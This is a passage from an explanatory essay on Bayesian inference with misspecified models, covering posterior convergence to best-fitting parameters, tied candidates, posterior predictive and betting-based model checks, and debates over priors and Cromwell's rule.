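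*Robust model selection using likelihood as data* (2026) describes a method that reports every model whose average loss is within a chosen margin of the smallest, rather than a single best model. A model's loss on an observation is the negative log-likelihood, which measures how badly the model predicted it. The method estimates each model's average loss and the uncertainty in that average. With a margin of 0.01, it would eventually keep both 42% and 60% for the fair coin, since their divergences differ by 0.0074. With the candidates 25%, 30%, 60% and 90%, it would keep only 60%.

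This works without knowledge of the true process. A model's average loss equals its divergence from the true process plus a quantity that is the same for every model, because it depends only on the true process. With enough data, we can therefore estimate how far each model is behind the best one, but not how far the best one is from the true process.

### What the theorem requires

Esponda and Pouzo assume that the signals are independent draws from one fixed distribution and, in this part of their work, that the learner's actions do not affect them. The set of parameters must be closed and bounded, so that the belief cannot keep drifting towards more extreme values. The predictions must change continuously with the parameter, and no parameter may give the signals probabilities too far from the true ones. The prior density must stay above some fixed positive number across the whole set.

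Berk's later *Consistency a Posteriori* (1970) gives conditions under which the posterior converges to a single point, again without assuming that the model is true. Exponential models, a large family that includes coin tosses and bell curves, meet these conditions under mild assumptions, so the posterior converges to a single point in most textbook examples.

Other models have no short list of parameters. Estimating the shape of an unknown curve, for instance, requires allowing for infinitely many shapes. Kleijn and van der Vaart (2006), in *Misspecification in Infinite-Dimensional Bayesian Statistics*, extend the theorem to such models. Their result requires the prior to put enough probability on distributions whose divergence is close to the minimum. It also requires that the model not be too rich, as measured by the number of small sets needed to cover it. The richer the model, the more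 slowly the posterior concentrates.

A rich model is dangerous because it can fit the past too well. Shalizi (2009), in *Dynamics of Bayesian Updating with Dependent Data and Misspecified Models*, points out that for any finite sequence of signals, some hypothesis gives that exact sequence a probability of one and predicts that it will repeat forever. This hypothesis fits the past better than any sensible rival, but it will generally fail soon afterwards. By then, another hypothesis of the same kind fits the longer sequence. If the prior gives such hypotheses too much weight, they can dominate the posterior at every stage, even though each has infinite divergence.

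*Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models* gives a less contrived example. It fits a standard regression to data whose noise varies more than the model allows. As the sample grows, the posterior moves to worse and worse models with more and more terms.

Shalizi's main result removes the requirement that signals be independent. If today's signal depends on yesterday's, the divergence of a single signal no longer describes the fit, so Shalizi uses the rate at which the divergence grows per signal in the long run. A parameter's posterior density then falls exponentially, at a rate equal to its own growth rate minus the lowest one available. The result requires conditions that link the prior to the true process. Shalizi found no way to guarantee convergence under a wrong model by restricting the prior alone, which is a problem for a learner who doesn't know the true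 process.

One of Shalizi's examples shows that having only false hypotheses can matter very little. The true process generates 0s and 1s, and the 1s always come in blocks of even length. The learner considers all models in which the next symbol depends on the last k symbols, for every whole number k. None of these models is right, because when the last k symbols are all 1s, they don't show whether the block so far is odd or even in length, and therefore whether another 1 must follow.

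But models with long enough memories come as close to the true process as one likes. The posterior keeps shifting to longer memory lengths and never settles on a single model. Shalizi also proves that the smallest available divergence rate limits how wrong the learner's forecasts can remain. Here that rate is zero, so the forecasts become as good as those of someone who knows the process.

### When two candidates tie

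The theorem guarantees only that the posterior will concentrate on the set of best-fitting parameters. If the set has two members, the posterior may never settle on one of them. Berk gave an example of this in 1966, and Esponda and Pouzo work through it with a fair coin and a learner who considers only a 25% or 75% chance of heads. Both candidates have a divergence of 0.144.

Apart from the prior, the odds again depend only on the lead of heads over tails, and here each extra head multiplies the odds of 75% by three. Because the coin is fair, the lead is equally likely to rise or fall by one with each toss, which makes it a random walk without drift. Such a walk provably reaches every level, however high or low, and returns to zero infinitely often. The learner's probability for 75% therefore gets arbitrarily close to 1, then arbitrarily close to 0, and repeats this forever. The prior doesn't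 affect this, because it only moves the starting point.

The learner is rarely undecided, as with Yang and Zhu's fair coin. After 10,000 tosses, the probability it assigns to 75% is between 1% and 99% in only about 4% of data sets.

Anyone watching a single learner might not see the swings, because random walks tend to stay on one side for very long stretches. After 10,000 tosses, there is about an even chance that the counts of heads and tails have not been equal since before toss 5,000. During such a stretch the learner would seem to have found the answer, but its forecasts would be close to 25% or 75%, which are equally wrong. The forecast is right only when the learner gives the two candidates equal weight, so that their errors cancel. Bayes's rule does not keep the weights equal, because it sets them by how probable each candidate is, not by how well a mixture of the two would forecast.

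Ties like this can occur only when the model has a gap. Kleijn and van der Vaart show that the best fit is essentially unique if the model contains every mixture of its members. A model with 25%, 75% and all their mixtures would include 50%, and the tie would disappear. They give a similar example with bell curves, in which the learner is certain that the mean is at most −1 or at least 1, but the true mean is zero. They call the situation somewhat artificial and say they know of no more interesting case among the large models they study. Their view is reasonable for estimating a curve, but gaps are normal when choosing between a few rival theories, as biologists do when they compare family trees, and a near-tie is then quite plausible.

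A tie can also be harmless. Suppose there are four possible outcomes, and in reality the first two each occur half the time and the others never do. *The Uniqueness of Exponential Second-Order Expected Utility* considers candidates that all give the first two outcomes 40% each but divide the remaining 20% differently between the third and fourth. These candidates fit equally well however much data arrives, so the learner's relative beliefs about them never change. The tie doesn't affect the learner's predictions of the outcomes that actually occur, but it would matter to someone who had to insure against the third outcome, because their opinion about that outcome would still come entirely from the prior.

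### Should equal misfit end in even odds?

Autzen (2018), in *Bayesian Convergence and the Fair-Balance Paradox*, argues that the behaviour of tied models exposes a flaw in Bayesian inference. The argument starts from the idea that accumulating evidence should count against false hypotheses. When two false hypotheses share all the probability, the evidence cannot count against both, because their probabilities must add up to one, so the most we can ask is that it favour neither. Autzen therefore proposes that the probabilities of two false models equally far from the truth should both approach one half. Autzen's weaker Bayesian Modesty Principle requires only that the chance of either model having a very high probability, say above 90%, should shrink to zero.

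Bayesian learners violate both principles. In Autzen's main example, a learner compares two hypotheses, that a coin favours heads and that it favours tails. Each hypothesis treats every bias in its direction as equally probable. The coin is actually fair. As the tosses accumulate, the learner's probability that the coin favours heads behaves like a number drawn at random between zero and one, so it exceeds 90% in a tenth of all data sets, no matter how large they are.

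The reason lies in the learner's belief about the exact bias, which forms a bell curve around the observed share of heads. The probability of "favours heads" is the area under the curve above 50%. With 5,082 heads in 10,000 tosses, the observed share is 1.64 standard deviations above one half, and the learner gives "favours heads" a probability of 95%. The curve narrows as data arrive, but the typical distance between the observed share and 50% shrinks just as fast, so this probability never settles on one value.

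This version of the problem is fairly mild. The same learner believes that the chance of heads is about 50.8%, give or take half a percentage point, which is nearly correct. Autzen accepts that looking at both beliefs would reveal the trouble. The problem is worse if the hypotheses leave a gap around one half, as when the learner is certain that the chance of heads is either above 60% or below 40%. Autzen proves that the probability of each hypothesis then goes to zero in half of all data sets and to one in the other half. Looking at the learner's belief about the exact bias no longer helps, because that belief concentrates at 60% or at 40%.

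If the hypotheses lie at different distances from the truth, belief eventually settles on the closer one. Autzen considers this case much more benign, but it is benign only for a learner with enough data, as the example of the coin with candidates of 42% and 60% showed.

I think Autzen's stronger principle is too demanding for a posterior probability. Suppose a coin must land heads either 40% or 60% of the time. A lead of 100 heads in 10,000 tosses is overwhelming evidence for 60%, and a rule that stayed near one half would ignore it. The learner's odds correctly show which hypothesis is more probable if one of them is true. But each hypothesis predicts a lead of about 2,000, either of heads or of tails, and this shared misfit cancels out of the odds. So the paradox is a good reason not to read a posterior of 99% as support for a model in its own right, but a weaker reason to think the odds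 are wrong.

### What the best-fitting parameter is good for

A learner that has settled on the best-fitting parameter has found the candidate with the highest average log-likelihood. How useful this is depends on what the learner wanted to know.

Even when the model is wrong, the belief sometimes settles on exactly the parameter the analyst wanted. Kleijn and van der Vaart consider regression, which estimates how the average of one quantity depends on another, such as exam results on hours of study. Analysts commonly assume that results scatter around the average in a bell curve. If the scatter has some other shape, the model is wrong, but under suitable conditions the posterior still settles on the correct relationship. This is because the best-fitting parameter under a bell curve is the one with the smallest average squared error, and the true average has that property whatever the shape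 of the scatter.

A learner using a wrong model can settle on the correct value for one quantity and a wrong value for another. Suppose a learner assumes that waiting times at a bus stop follow a bell curve of known width. The times actually follow an exponential distribution with an average of 10 minutes, so short waits are common and a few are very long. The learner's belief about the average settles on 10 minutes, which is correct. But the average of a bell curve is also its median, so the learner becomes just as certain that half of all waits last longer than 10 minutes, when the true median is 6.9 minutes.

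The theorem identifies the best prediction, and the learner adopts the state its model attaches to that prediction. With the broken detector, that state is the wrong answer to the main question.

The best fit can also be a poor basis for a decision. In the example of the coin that lands heads 67% of the time, the learner settles on 40% rather than 90%. Offered an even-money bet, this learner backs tails and loses an average of 34 cents per dollar staked. A learner certain of 90%, which fits worse, would back heads and gain an average of 34 cents. At other odds, the first learner can do better. If a ticket that pays a dollar on heads costs 80 cents, the second learner buys it and loses an average of 13 cents, while the first declines.

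*Rates of Convergence of Generalised Variational Inference Posteriors under Prior Misspecification* (2025) notes that, under a wrong model, the parameter with the smallest divergence may not be the best one to aim for. *Robust Comparative Statics with Misspecified Bayesian Learning* (2024) compares an agent who has settled on a wrong parameter with one who has learned the true parameter. It proves that the first agent never does better on average and gives an upper limit on the loss. But a learner whose model excludes the truth has only wrong parameters to choose from, and this result does not compare those with one another.

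So the reasons for using log-likelihood to measure fit matter. *Bayesian inference under model misspecification* (2026) reviews the most coherent account of what a posterior means when the model is wrong. On this account, the posterior is the distribution that best balances low average log loss on the data against closeness to the prior. It remains valid for anyone who accepts that this balance is the right thing to optimise.

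The usual argument for log loss is that it is the only measure that gives the best average score to the true probabilities and depends only on the probability the model gave to what actually happened. This argument fails for a coin, because with two outcomes the probability of one fixes the probability of the other, so squared error has both properties too. For a coin that lands heads 67% of the time, squared error would choose 90% over 40%, because 90% is 23 points away and 40% is 27. The belief goes to 40% because Bayes's rule uses log loss, but a learner with bets to place may have no particular reason to prefer that answer.

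A decision-maker might still act on the best-fitting value as if it were the true one. *True and Pseudo-True Parameters* (2026) finds that the justification for this is fragile because it depends on what the decision-maker believes about how the model is wrong.

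## Check the data against the model

The misfit cancels out of the odds, so after 10,000 readings from the broken detector the learner is almost certain of state A, just as it would be with a working detector in state A. Someone has to compare the data with the model's predictions to notice the misfit.

The statistician George Box concluded that science needs two kinds of inference, which *Sampling and Bayes' Inference in Scientific Modelling and Robustness* (1980) calls estimation and criticism. Estimation takes the model for granted and works out its parameters, while criticism compares the data with the model's predictions. In *An Apology for Ecumenism in Statistics* (1982), Box argues that Bayes's rule completely solves the problem of estimation, but that the posterior "can supply no information about the adequacy of the model".

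### Why a low probability is not enough

A low probability for the data does not show that a model is wrong, because the probability of the whole sequence falls with every reading even when the model is right. In state A, any particular sequence of 100 readings with 60 *a* signals has a probability of about 6 × 10^−30, although 60 is the most likely count. After 1,000 typical readings from a working detector, the probability is about 10^−292.

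Comparing the probabilities of sequences of the same length doesn't help either. In state A, *a* is more likely than *b*, so replacing one *b* with an *a* makes a sequence 1.5 times as probable. A particular sequence with 90 *a* signals in 100 is therefore about 190,000 times as probable as one with 60. The most probable sequence is 100 *a* signals in a row, which would make most people suspect a faulty detector.

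A count of 90 *a* signals is suspicious because so few sequences have it. About 10^28 sequences have 60 *a* signals, but only about 2 × 10^13 have 90. In state A, a count of 60 therefore has a probability of about 8%, while a count of 90 is almost impossible.

A check must therefore compare some feature of the data with the values the model would usually produce. Dutta and Moran (2026), in *Aggregated Posterior Predictive Checks for Generative Modeling*, list three ingredients: a distribution that generates imaginary data, a function that reduces a data set to one number, and real data for comparison. The procedures below differ mainly in where they get the imaginary data and which real data they use.

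### Predict the data from the prior

Box's check uses the predictive distribution of the whole data set, calculated before any data arrive:

P(data) = sum over states of P(data | state) × P(state)

Box then adds up the predictive probabilities of all outcomes that are no more probable than the observed one. If the total is small, the observation is among the outcomes least likely under the model. The same calculation works for a feature of the data, such as the count of *a* signals.

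In Box's example, someone is about to run ten trials and expects a success rate of around 20%, with a prior worth about 20 earlier trials. Three successes would be unsurprising, with a predictive probability of 0.17, but eight or more have a total predictive probability of only about 0.001. The posterior would be a smooth curve either way, centred on 23% after three successes or 40% after eight. Only the predictive calculation shows that eight successes are a reason to doubt the prior or the way the trials were run.

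For the learner with the broken detector, the predictive distribution of the count has two equally likely humps, one near 600 *a* signals in 1,000 readings and one near 400, with almost no probability halfway between. The observed count of 550 lies in the gap, and Box's total is again about 0.001. A cruder check would compute only the probability of a count of 550 or lower. That probability is about one half, because the learner thought state B as likely as state A, so this check would find nothing wrong.

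These predictions depend on the prior, which can hide a fault in the signal model. Someone who initially considers every frequency of *a* equally probable gives each count from 0 to 1,000 the same predictive probability, so no count could surprise them. A badly chosen prior can also make the check fail when the signal model is right.

### Simulate data from the fitted model

Posterior predictive checks generate the imaginary data from what the learner believes after seeing the real data. Rubin (1984), in *Bayesianly Justifiable and Relevant Frequency Calculations for the Applied Statistician*, argues that a Bayesian's tools should include calculations of how often things would happen if the model were true. He opposes putting all effort into specifying one model and then only applying Bayes's rule.

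The procedure has four steps:

1. Draw a parameter value from the posterior.
2. Simulate a data set of the same size as the real one, using that value.
3. Calculate the chosen feature T for the simulated data.
4. Repeat many times, and find the share of simulations in which T is at least as large as in the real data.

This share is the *posterior predictive p-value*. A value close to zero or one means the fitted model rarely produces data like the real data in this respect. After 1,000 readings, the learner with the broken detector is certain of state A, so its simulated counts cluster around 600. Fewer than one simulation in 1,000 has a count as low as 550.

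Gelman and Shalizi generally prefer graphs to p-values, because a graph can show how a model fails as well as that it fails. In a study of American voters, Gelman's team first assumed that income had the same effect on voting in every part of the country. They plotted the model's predictions against survey averages and saw that the model did not fit. When they let the effect vary, they found that rich and poor voters differ much more in poor places such as Mississippi than in rich ones such as Connecticut.

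The choice of feature matters because the model has already adjusted to the data. Suppose a more flexible learner starts with every frequency of *a* equally probable. After 550 *a* signals in 1,000 readings, its posterior centres on 55%, its simulated counts centre on 550, and its p-value for the count is about one half. The p-value would be about one half for almost any other count too, so checking the count cannot reveal a fault in the model.

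This learner needs to check a feature that its model has not fitted, such as how often the detector switches between *a* and *b*. Independent readings at 55% would switch about 494 times in 1,000, give or take 16. A detector that tends to repeat its last reading might switch only 400 times, and the simulations would almost never produce so few switches. The lecture notes *Posterior Predictive Checks* recommend choosing a feature that reflects what we want the model to get right.

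### Does the check use the data twice?

Critics complain that a posterior predictive check uses the same data to fit the model and to test it. If a model is right, a conventional p-value is equally likely to fall anywhere between zero and one, so it falls below 0.05 in 5% of cases. Tesso and Vehtari (2026) explain in *LOO-PIT predictive model checking* that posterior predictive p-values tend to cluster around one half instead. According to *Asymptotically well-calibrated Bayesian p-value using the Kolmogorov-Smirnov statistic* (2025), this makes the check worse at detecting a wrong model.

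Defenders reply that the analyst conditions on the data only once, to get the posterior, and that the resulting p-value is an ordinary posterior probability. *Discussion with Sander Greenland on posterior predictive checks* (Gelman, 2014) calls the uneven distribution of these p-values "a feature not a bug". Gelman sees the dispute as depending on whether the goal is to reject models at a fixed error rate or to explore how they fail.

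Gelman's reply is convincing for someone who uses graphs to improve a model. It is less useful to someone who needs a warning system and must know how many faults it will miss. The complaint has little force in the dogmatic learner's case, though, because a model that allows only 40% or 60% cannot adjust to a frequency of 55%.

One way to repair the check for more flexible models is to recalibrate the p-values after calculating them, as *Post-Processing Posterior Predictive P-values* (2026) does. Another is to fit the model to part of the data and test it on the rest. Dutta and Moran note that this hold-out check has the right error rate under standard conditions, but Tesso and Vehtari point out that fitting the model to less data may make faults harder to detect.

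Tesso and Vehtari study a compromise that predicts each observation from all the others. For each observation, they calculate the predictive probability of a value no higher than the observed one. If the model is right, these probabilities should be spread almost evenly between zero and one. But any two of the predictions rely on nearly the same data, so the probabilities are not independent. Standard tests don't account for this dependence, so they reject wrong models less often than they should. Tesso and Vehtari prove that the dependence matters in finite samples and develop tests that allow for it.

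### Check the forecasts as they are made

When signals arrive one at a time, the learner can forecast each one before seeing it. Comparing these forecasts with what happens tests the model on data it has not already used. A forecaster is *well calibrated* if events it gives a probability of 60% happen about 60% of the time.

The statistician Philip Dawid proved in 1982 that Bayesian forecasters must expect to be well calibrated. Suppose someone picks out an endless series of occasions by a rule that uses only past events, such as "every reading that follows a *b*". According to the forecaster's own probabilities, the gap between the average forecast and the observed frequency on those occasions will almost surely shrink to zero. This is because each forecast equals the expected outcome given the past, so each error has an expected value of zero and the errors average out over time.

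As with Doob's theorem, the guarantee holds under the learner's own probabilities. Over the first 1,000 typical readings from the broken detector, the learner's forecasts add up to about 597 *a* signals, but only 550 arrive. If the forecasts were right, the total would have a standard deviation of about 15, so the gap is three standard deviations. After 10,000 readings it is about ten. The learner gave probability zero to such a gap persisting forever, so it has no plan for that case.

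This check is demanding because the tester can choose which occasions to include. If a detector alternates strictly between *a* and *b*, a constant 50% forecast for *a* is calibrated overall. But *a* appears every time after a *b*, so the forecast fails on those readings.

Statisticians also use the word "calibration" for a test of whether software calculates correctly. In simulation-based calibration, they draw a parameter from the prior, simulate data from it, and see whether the software recovers the parameter as often as it should. King (2026), in *Posterior simulation-based calibration tests of phylogenetic dating methods*, applies a version of this test to software that dates family trees, using data on Indo-European languages and horseflies. The software passed in both cases, although separate checks showed that the model of how trees grow was misspecified. It could still pass because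 the simulated data come from the model itself, and the dogmatic learner's arithmetic would pass for the same reason.

### Bet against the model

Someone who watches forecasts continuously also risks more false alarms, because each look at the data is a new chance of one. *Bayes with No Shame* (2026) simulates 200 tosses of a fair coin and applies a standard 5% test of fairness after 10, 20, 50, 100 and 200 tosses. At least one of the five tests wrongly rejects the fair coin in 16.5% of the simulations.

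Betting tests avoid this problem. An imaginary gambler starts with one dollar and bets on each reading at odds the learner considers fair. If the learner's model is right, no strategy gives the gambler an expected profit, so a large profit is evidence against the model. *Claims, Designs, and Guarantees* (2026), a review of ten years of statistical reform, explains *e-values*, the measure of evidence used in these tests, as this gambler's winnings.

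Let f be the learner's probability that the next reading is *a*, and let g be the gambler's. The gambler can place bets that multiply the dollar by g/f if *a* appears and by (1 − g)/(1 − f) if *b* appears. If f is correct, the average multiplier is

f × (g/f) + (1 − f) × (1 − g)/(1 − f) = g + (1 − g) = 1

After many readings, the gambler's wealth equals the probability that the gambler's forecasts gave the whole sequence, divided by the probability that the learner's forecasts gave it. This ratio compares the learner's model with a description outside it, which the learner's posterior odds did not do.

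If the model is right, the probability that such a gambler's wealth ever reaches c dollars is at most 1/c. This is *Ville's inequality*, which the mathematician Jean Ville published in 1939. To see why it holds, suppose the gambler stops on reaching $20. The bets are fair and the wealth is never negative, so the average final wealth is at most $1. If the gambler reached $20 more than one time in 20, those successes alone would bring the average above $1.

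An alarm that goes off at $20 therefore has at most a 5% chance of ever going off falsely, even if nobody decides in advance when to look or when to stop. In the coin simulation from *Bayes with No Shame*, a betting test with this threshold gave a false alarm in 3.1% of cases.

### How fast the gambler wins

The gambler's profit depends on forecasting better than the learner. The engineer from the worked example knows that the broken detector shows *a* 55% of the time, and can bet accordingly. A gambler who doesn't know this can start by treating every frequency as equally probable and learn from the readings. After seeing *a* in r of n readings, this gambler gives the next reading a probability of (r + 1)/(n + 2) of being *a*.

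A gambler who wants to discredit the whole model must win bets against both states the learner considers. State B fits the data far worse than state A, so only the outcome of the bets against state A is in doubt. The table shows a typical run, in which 55% of the readings are *a*.

| Readings | Learner's odds for A over B | Probability of so low a count in state A | Open-minded gambler's wealth | Engineer's wealth |
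|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 58 to 1 | 0.18 | $0.21 | $1.67 |
| 500 | 6 × 10^8 to 1 | 0.013 | $0.73 | $13 |
| 1,000 | 4 × 10^17 to 1 | 0.0007 | $7 | $170 |
| 2,000 | 2 × 10^35 to 1 | 3 × 10^−6 | $800 | $29,000 |

The open-minded gambler loses money at first, because forecasts based on a few readings are often worse than a forecast of 60%. The gambler's wealth doesn't return to $1 until almost 600 readings have arrived, and it reaches $20 after about 1,230. The learner is more than 99.9% sure of A after about 170 readings, so anyone who acts on its confidence will probably have acted long before the alarm goes off.

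The engineer reaches $20 after about 580 readings, so most of the delay comes from not knowing the true frequency. The rest arises because 55% and 60% are too close for anyone to tell apart quickly.

The probability of a count this low after 1,000 readings has its usual meaning only for someone who planned to check once, at that point. The gambler's $7 looks like much weaker evidence against the model because the gambler's method allows for checking after every reading.

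A gambler with bad forecasts may never win, even against a wrong model. In *Bayes, E-values, and Testing*, Polson, Sokolov and Zantedeschi (2026) simulate a coin that lands heads 55% of the time and a model that puts the chance at 50%. Their gambler bets as if the chance were 80%, which is much further from the truth, and so loses steadily. In 500 simulations of 300 tosses each, the alarm never went off. The gambler has the dogmatic learner's problem, because the bet only compares two false descriptions of the coin. Polson and colleagues recommend spreading the bets over many alternatives, as the open-minded gambler does.

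*Sequential Structure-Sensitive Residual Diagnostics for PDE Inverse Problems* (Kazlauskaite, 2026) applies this idea to computer models in physics that infer something hidden, such as the friction under an ice stream, from measurements at the surface. Kazlauskaite divides the initial stake equally among 156 bets, each on a different pattern in the model's errors. If the errors do follow one of these patterns, the bet on it grows and eventually makes up most of the total. The total is then at least 1/156 of what it would have been if the whole stake had been on that pattern.

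In one simulated example, a model of diffusion used the wrong formula for how easily a substance spreads. The model always passed a common check for errors much larger than the known measurement noise. The betting test typically rejected it after about 45 of the 501 measurements. A stricter test of error size also caught the fault, but needed all 501.

The betting test cannot detect errors that match none of its 156 patterns. Its guarantee against false alarms also requires the analyst to fit the model on data that the test does not use.

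### Who should respond to the alarm?

The dogmatic learner can run any of these checks, but it will attribute a failed check to chance, as it does every other misfit, so someone else has to treat the failure as possible evidence against the model.

Gelman and Shalizi compare this to the *principal–agent problem* in economics, where a principal, such as an employer, relies on an agent it cannot fully monitor. Here the principal is the scientist who doubts the model, and the agent is the idealised Bayesian learner or the software that imitates it. Gelman and Shalizi argue that the scientist must supervise the agent by checking the model, and that this checking is not itself Bayesian updating.

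Mark Schervish takes the opposite view in a 1995 textbook. He argues that if a model contains every distribution someone is willing to consider, that person cannot reject it without giving up probability models altogether. If they are willing to consider other distributions, he says, they should add them to the model and update as usual. On this view, testing a model without comparing it to an alternative has no role in Bayesian statistics.

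A related reply is that every check informally compares the model with alternatives that nobody has written down. People don't question a lottery draw just because the winner had a one in ten million chance, but they do if the winner is the organiser's sister, because a rigged draw would make that result much more probable. Similarly, people count the *a* signals because they can imagine a detector with the wrong frequency, and count the switches because they can imagine one that repeats itself. *Post-Processing Posterior Predictive P-values* also draws no sharp line between checking and comparing models, since using checks to reject four models out of five and accept the fifth is already a comparison.

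Gelman and Shalizi answer that scientists often know a theory is in trouble before they have a replacement. For example, by the early twentieth century physicists had found several results that Newtonian physics could not explain. It was clear that something had to change, even though relativity and quantum mechanics had not yet arrived. Gelman and Shalizi also describe a study of how redrawing electoral districts affects partisan bias. The original model assumed that redistricting shifted the bias by a constant amount. The researchers saw from a graph that this was wrong, and only then thought of a model in which the main effect was to reduce bias towards either party.

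They also don't think one can simply add "none of the above" to the list of hypotheses. Nobody knows how probable the data would be under that hypothesis, and even if someone did, adding it could substantially change the other probabilities.

The example of the open-minded gambler suggests that both sides are partly right. The gambler couldn't make money without an alternative, which supports the view that checks involve comparisons. But the gambler didn't need to believe the alternative or give it a prior probability, and the alternative didn't have to include the right explanation of the fault. If the learner had included the same alternative in its prior, the comparison would have been ordinary updating. So the two sides disagree about whether people can list all the relevant alternatives in advance. In the redistricting study the researchers hadn't, and Gelman and Shalizi's position describes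 that kind of research better.

### When a false model matters

Gelman and Shalizi already assume that their models are false, so they do not check them to prove it. A model can fail a check because of a harmless error. Suppose that the detector works, but shows *a* on 59% of readings in state A and 41% in state B, instead of 60% and 40%. If the state is A, the learner will correctly become certain of A. But after 50,000 typical readings, the count of *a* will be 4.6 standard deviations below what the learner expects, and every check on the count will reject the model.

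Conversely, the learner who is certain that p is 0.55 is wrong about the state but will almost always pass any check on readings from the broken detector. To find its mistake, it would have to test the detector somewhere it knows is in state B.

A check can miss a large error in the prediction someone needs if it measures something else. In Kazlauskaite's diffusion example, the accepted model passed a common check and its errors were small on average, but its prediction near one edge of the material was off by 15.3%, and more data did not reduce this error.

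A model can also be useful despite a false assumption. Dutta and Moran simulate data from two clusters and fit a model that assumes the hidden causes follow a single bell curve. Data simulated from that bell curve do not match new observations. But when they instead draw the hidden causes from those the fitted model infers from the observed data, the simulated data pass their check, which compares averages. The assumption is wrong in both cases, but it matters only when someone uses it to generate data.

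Passing a check is good evidence only if the check would probably have caught an error that matters. Gelman and Shalizi call this *severity*, a term from the philosopher Deborah Mayo. If someone checks the detector after 100 readings and rejects state A when there are 51 or fewer *a* signals, the check gives a false alarm about 4% of the time. The broken detector would pass it about three times out of four. Passing is therefore weak evidence that the detector works, although the learner is typically already 98% sure of A.

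A failed check does not identify the cause either. *Detecting Model Misspecification in Bayesian Inverse Problems via Variational Gradient Descent* (2025) observes that a failed posterior predictive check may give little guidance on how to build a better model. In *Bayesian model criticism using uniform parametrization checks*, Covington and Miller (2025) try to locate the fault. They rewrite every random part of the model, including the parameters and each observation, as a number that should be equally likely to fall anywhere between zero and one. They can then test any group of these numbers separately. For the learner with the broken detector, the numbers for the readings would look wrong, but the number for the state would look normal because the learner considered A plausible from the start.

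Even this would not settle what the learner should believe about the state. A frequency of 55% could come from a detector that ignores the state, so that the readings are no evidence about it. It could also come from a weak detector that shows *a* 55% of the time in state A and 45% in state B, and then the readings are still strong evidence for A. Both explanations fit the readings equally well, so the choice between them depends on what the learner knew about detectors beforehand.

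## Decide whether the prior or the updating rule is at fault

The dogmatic learner cannot choose between those two explanations because it gave both probability zero before the first reading. It becomes almost certain of the wrong state, but philosophers and statisticians disagree about whether it has done anything irrational.

Critics of the learner usually blame its prior, because no updating rule that only reweights the learner's hypotheses can give any probability to one that starts at zero. A rule that counted each reading for half as much would only slow the growth of the enormous odds that the learner reached after 10,000 updates. In this debate the prior includes the signal model, because being certain of a model means putting all the prior probability on one account of the signals.

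### Leave some probability for being mistaken

The British statistician Dennis Lindley thought people should reserve the probabilities zero and one for statements that logic alone can settle. He named this *Cromwell's rule*, after Oliver Cromwell, who in 1650 begged the Church of Scotland to "think it possible you may be mistaken". In Lindley's example, someone who thinks there is one chance in a million that the moon is made of green cheese can change their mind if astronauts come back with cheese, which would be impossible if they had started at zero.

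The best argument for the rule is that a small probability for a fault hardly affects the learner's beliefs if the model is right, and can grow with the data if the model is wrong. Suppose the learner thinks there is one chance in a thousand that the detector is broken. A broken detector gives *a* with the same frequency whatever the state, and the learner considers every value of that frequency equally probable. After 170 typical readings from the 55% detector, this learner is still more than 99.8% sure of A, much like the dogmatic one. But after about 1,900 readings, "broken" becomes more probable than "working, in state A", and the learner's belief in A starts to fall back towards one half. If the learner had given the fault only one chance in a million, this would have taken about 3,300 readings, only 1,400 more.

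Cromwell's rule would therefore change the prior that the learner sets before the first reading, but the benefit, like the gambler's alarm, would come too late to help anyone who acts after 170 readings.

The rule also doesn't specify which faults should get the spare probability. If the learner had reserved its one chance in a thousand for a detector that always shows *a*, the first *b* would have ruled out that fault and left the learner fully certain of its original model. To avoid this, some philosophers require *regularity*, which means giving a positive probability to every possibility.

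### Why some zeros are unavoidable

Regularity is impossible with ordinary probabilities when there are too many possibilities. At most one possibility can have a probability above one half, at most two can have a probability above one third, and so on. We can therefore put every possibility with a positive probability on a numbered list by going through these fractions in order. But the chance of *a* could be any number between zero and one, and Georg Cantor proved that no such list contains all of those numbers. Almost all of them must therefore have probability zero.

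Possibilities that would otherwise get probability zero could instead get infinitesimal probabilities, which are greater than zero but smaller than any ordinary positive number. The philosopher Timothy Williamson objected to this in 2007 using the example of a fair coin that lands heads forever. Call the probability of this x. The first toss must land heads, and so must every toss after it, so x is half the probability of heads forever from the second toss on. But that is also an endless run of heads, only starting one toss later, so its probability should be x too. Only zero is equal to half of itself, so x can't be infinitesimal. Anyone who defends regularity, the view that every possibility should have a probability above zero, has to hold that starting one toss later changes the probability.

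The usual substitute is a prior with *full support*, which gives a positive probability to every interval of frequencies, however narrow. Each exact frequency may still have probability zero. A uniform prior, for example, has full support.

Full support is enough for learning the true value in problems like the detector's. A prior is *consistent* at a parameter value if, when that value is true, the posterior almost surely concentrates around it. *Bayesian Orgulity* (Belot, 2013) reports a theorem that David Freedman proved in 1963. If there are finitely many kinds of signal, a prior is consistent at a value exactly when every neighbourhood of that value has positive prior probability. The dogmatic learner's prior is consistent only at 40% and 60%. With full support, the learner would have discovered that the detector shows *a* 55% of the time.

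### Right by its own lights

Subjective Bayesians such as Savage and the Italian mathematician Bruno de Finetti don't accept that the learner needed a different prior, because they think there is no objective probability model for a person's beliefs to match. They ask only that beliefs be *coherent*, which rules out accepting a set of bets that loses money however things turn out. The dogmatic learner passes this test. The gamblers who bet against its forecasts made money because *a* came up 55% of the time, but would have lost if it had come up 60% of the time. On this view, the learner updated correctly given its beliefs, and only an outsider with other beliefs can call its model wrong.

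Diaconis and Freedman, prominent critics of common priors, still say in *On the Consistency of Bayes Estimates* (1986) that statisticians who really have a sharply defined prior should use it. For those statisticians, they call a failure to which the prior gives probability zero "an irrelevant nuisance".

Few people really have such a prior, since hardly anyone believes that a detector must show *a* on exactly 40% or exactly 60% of readings. Diaconis and Freedman suggest testing a prior before any data arrive with the "what if" method, which develops an idea that the statistician I. J. Good published in 1950. The learner invents some data, computes the posterior, and asks whether it matches what they would believe after seeing those data. Someone who imagines 5,500 *a* signals in 10,000 readings and finds odds of 10^176 to one absurd has learned that the prior does not express their opinion,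 and can change it without giving up any Bayesian principle. Someone who accepts those odds has no reason to change the prior or the updating rule.

Diaconis and Freedman also show that the most revealing imaginary data are those that some parameter value makes far more probable than the prior as a whole does, because the posterior is then most sensitive to small changes in the prior. For 2,000 typical readings from the broken detector, the ratio of these two probabilities is about 59,000. If the learner moved one part in 59,000 of its prior to "the detector always shows *a* 55% of the time", that hypothesis would end up about as probable as state A. Someone whose near-certainty depends on so small a part of their prior should want to know whether that part reflects what they believe.

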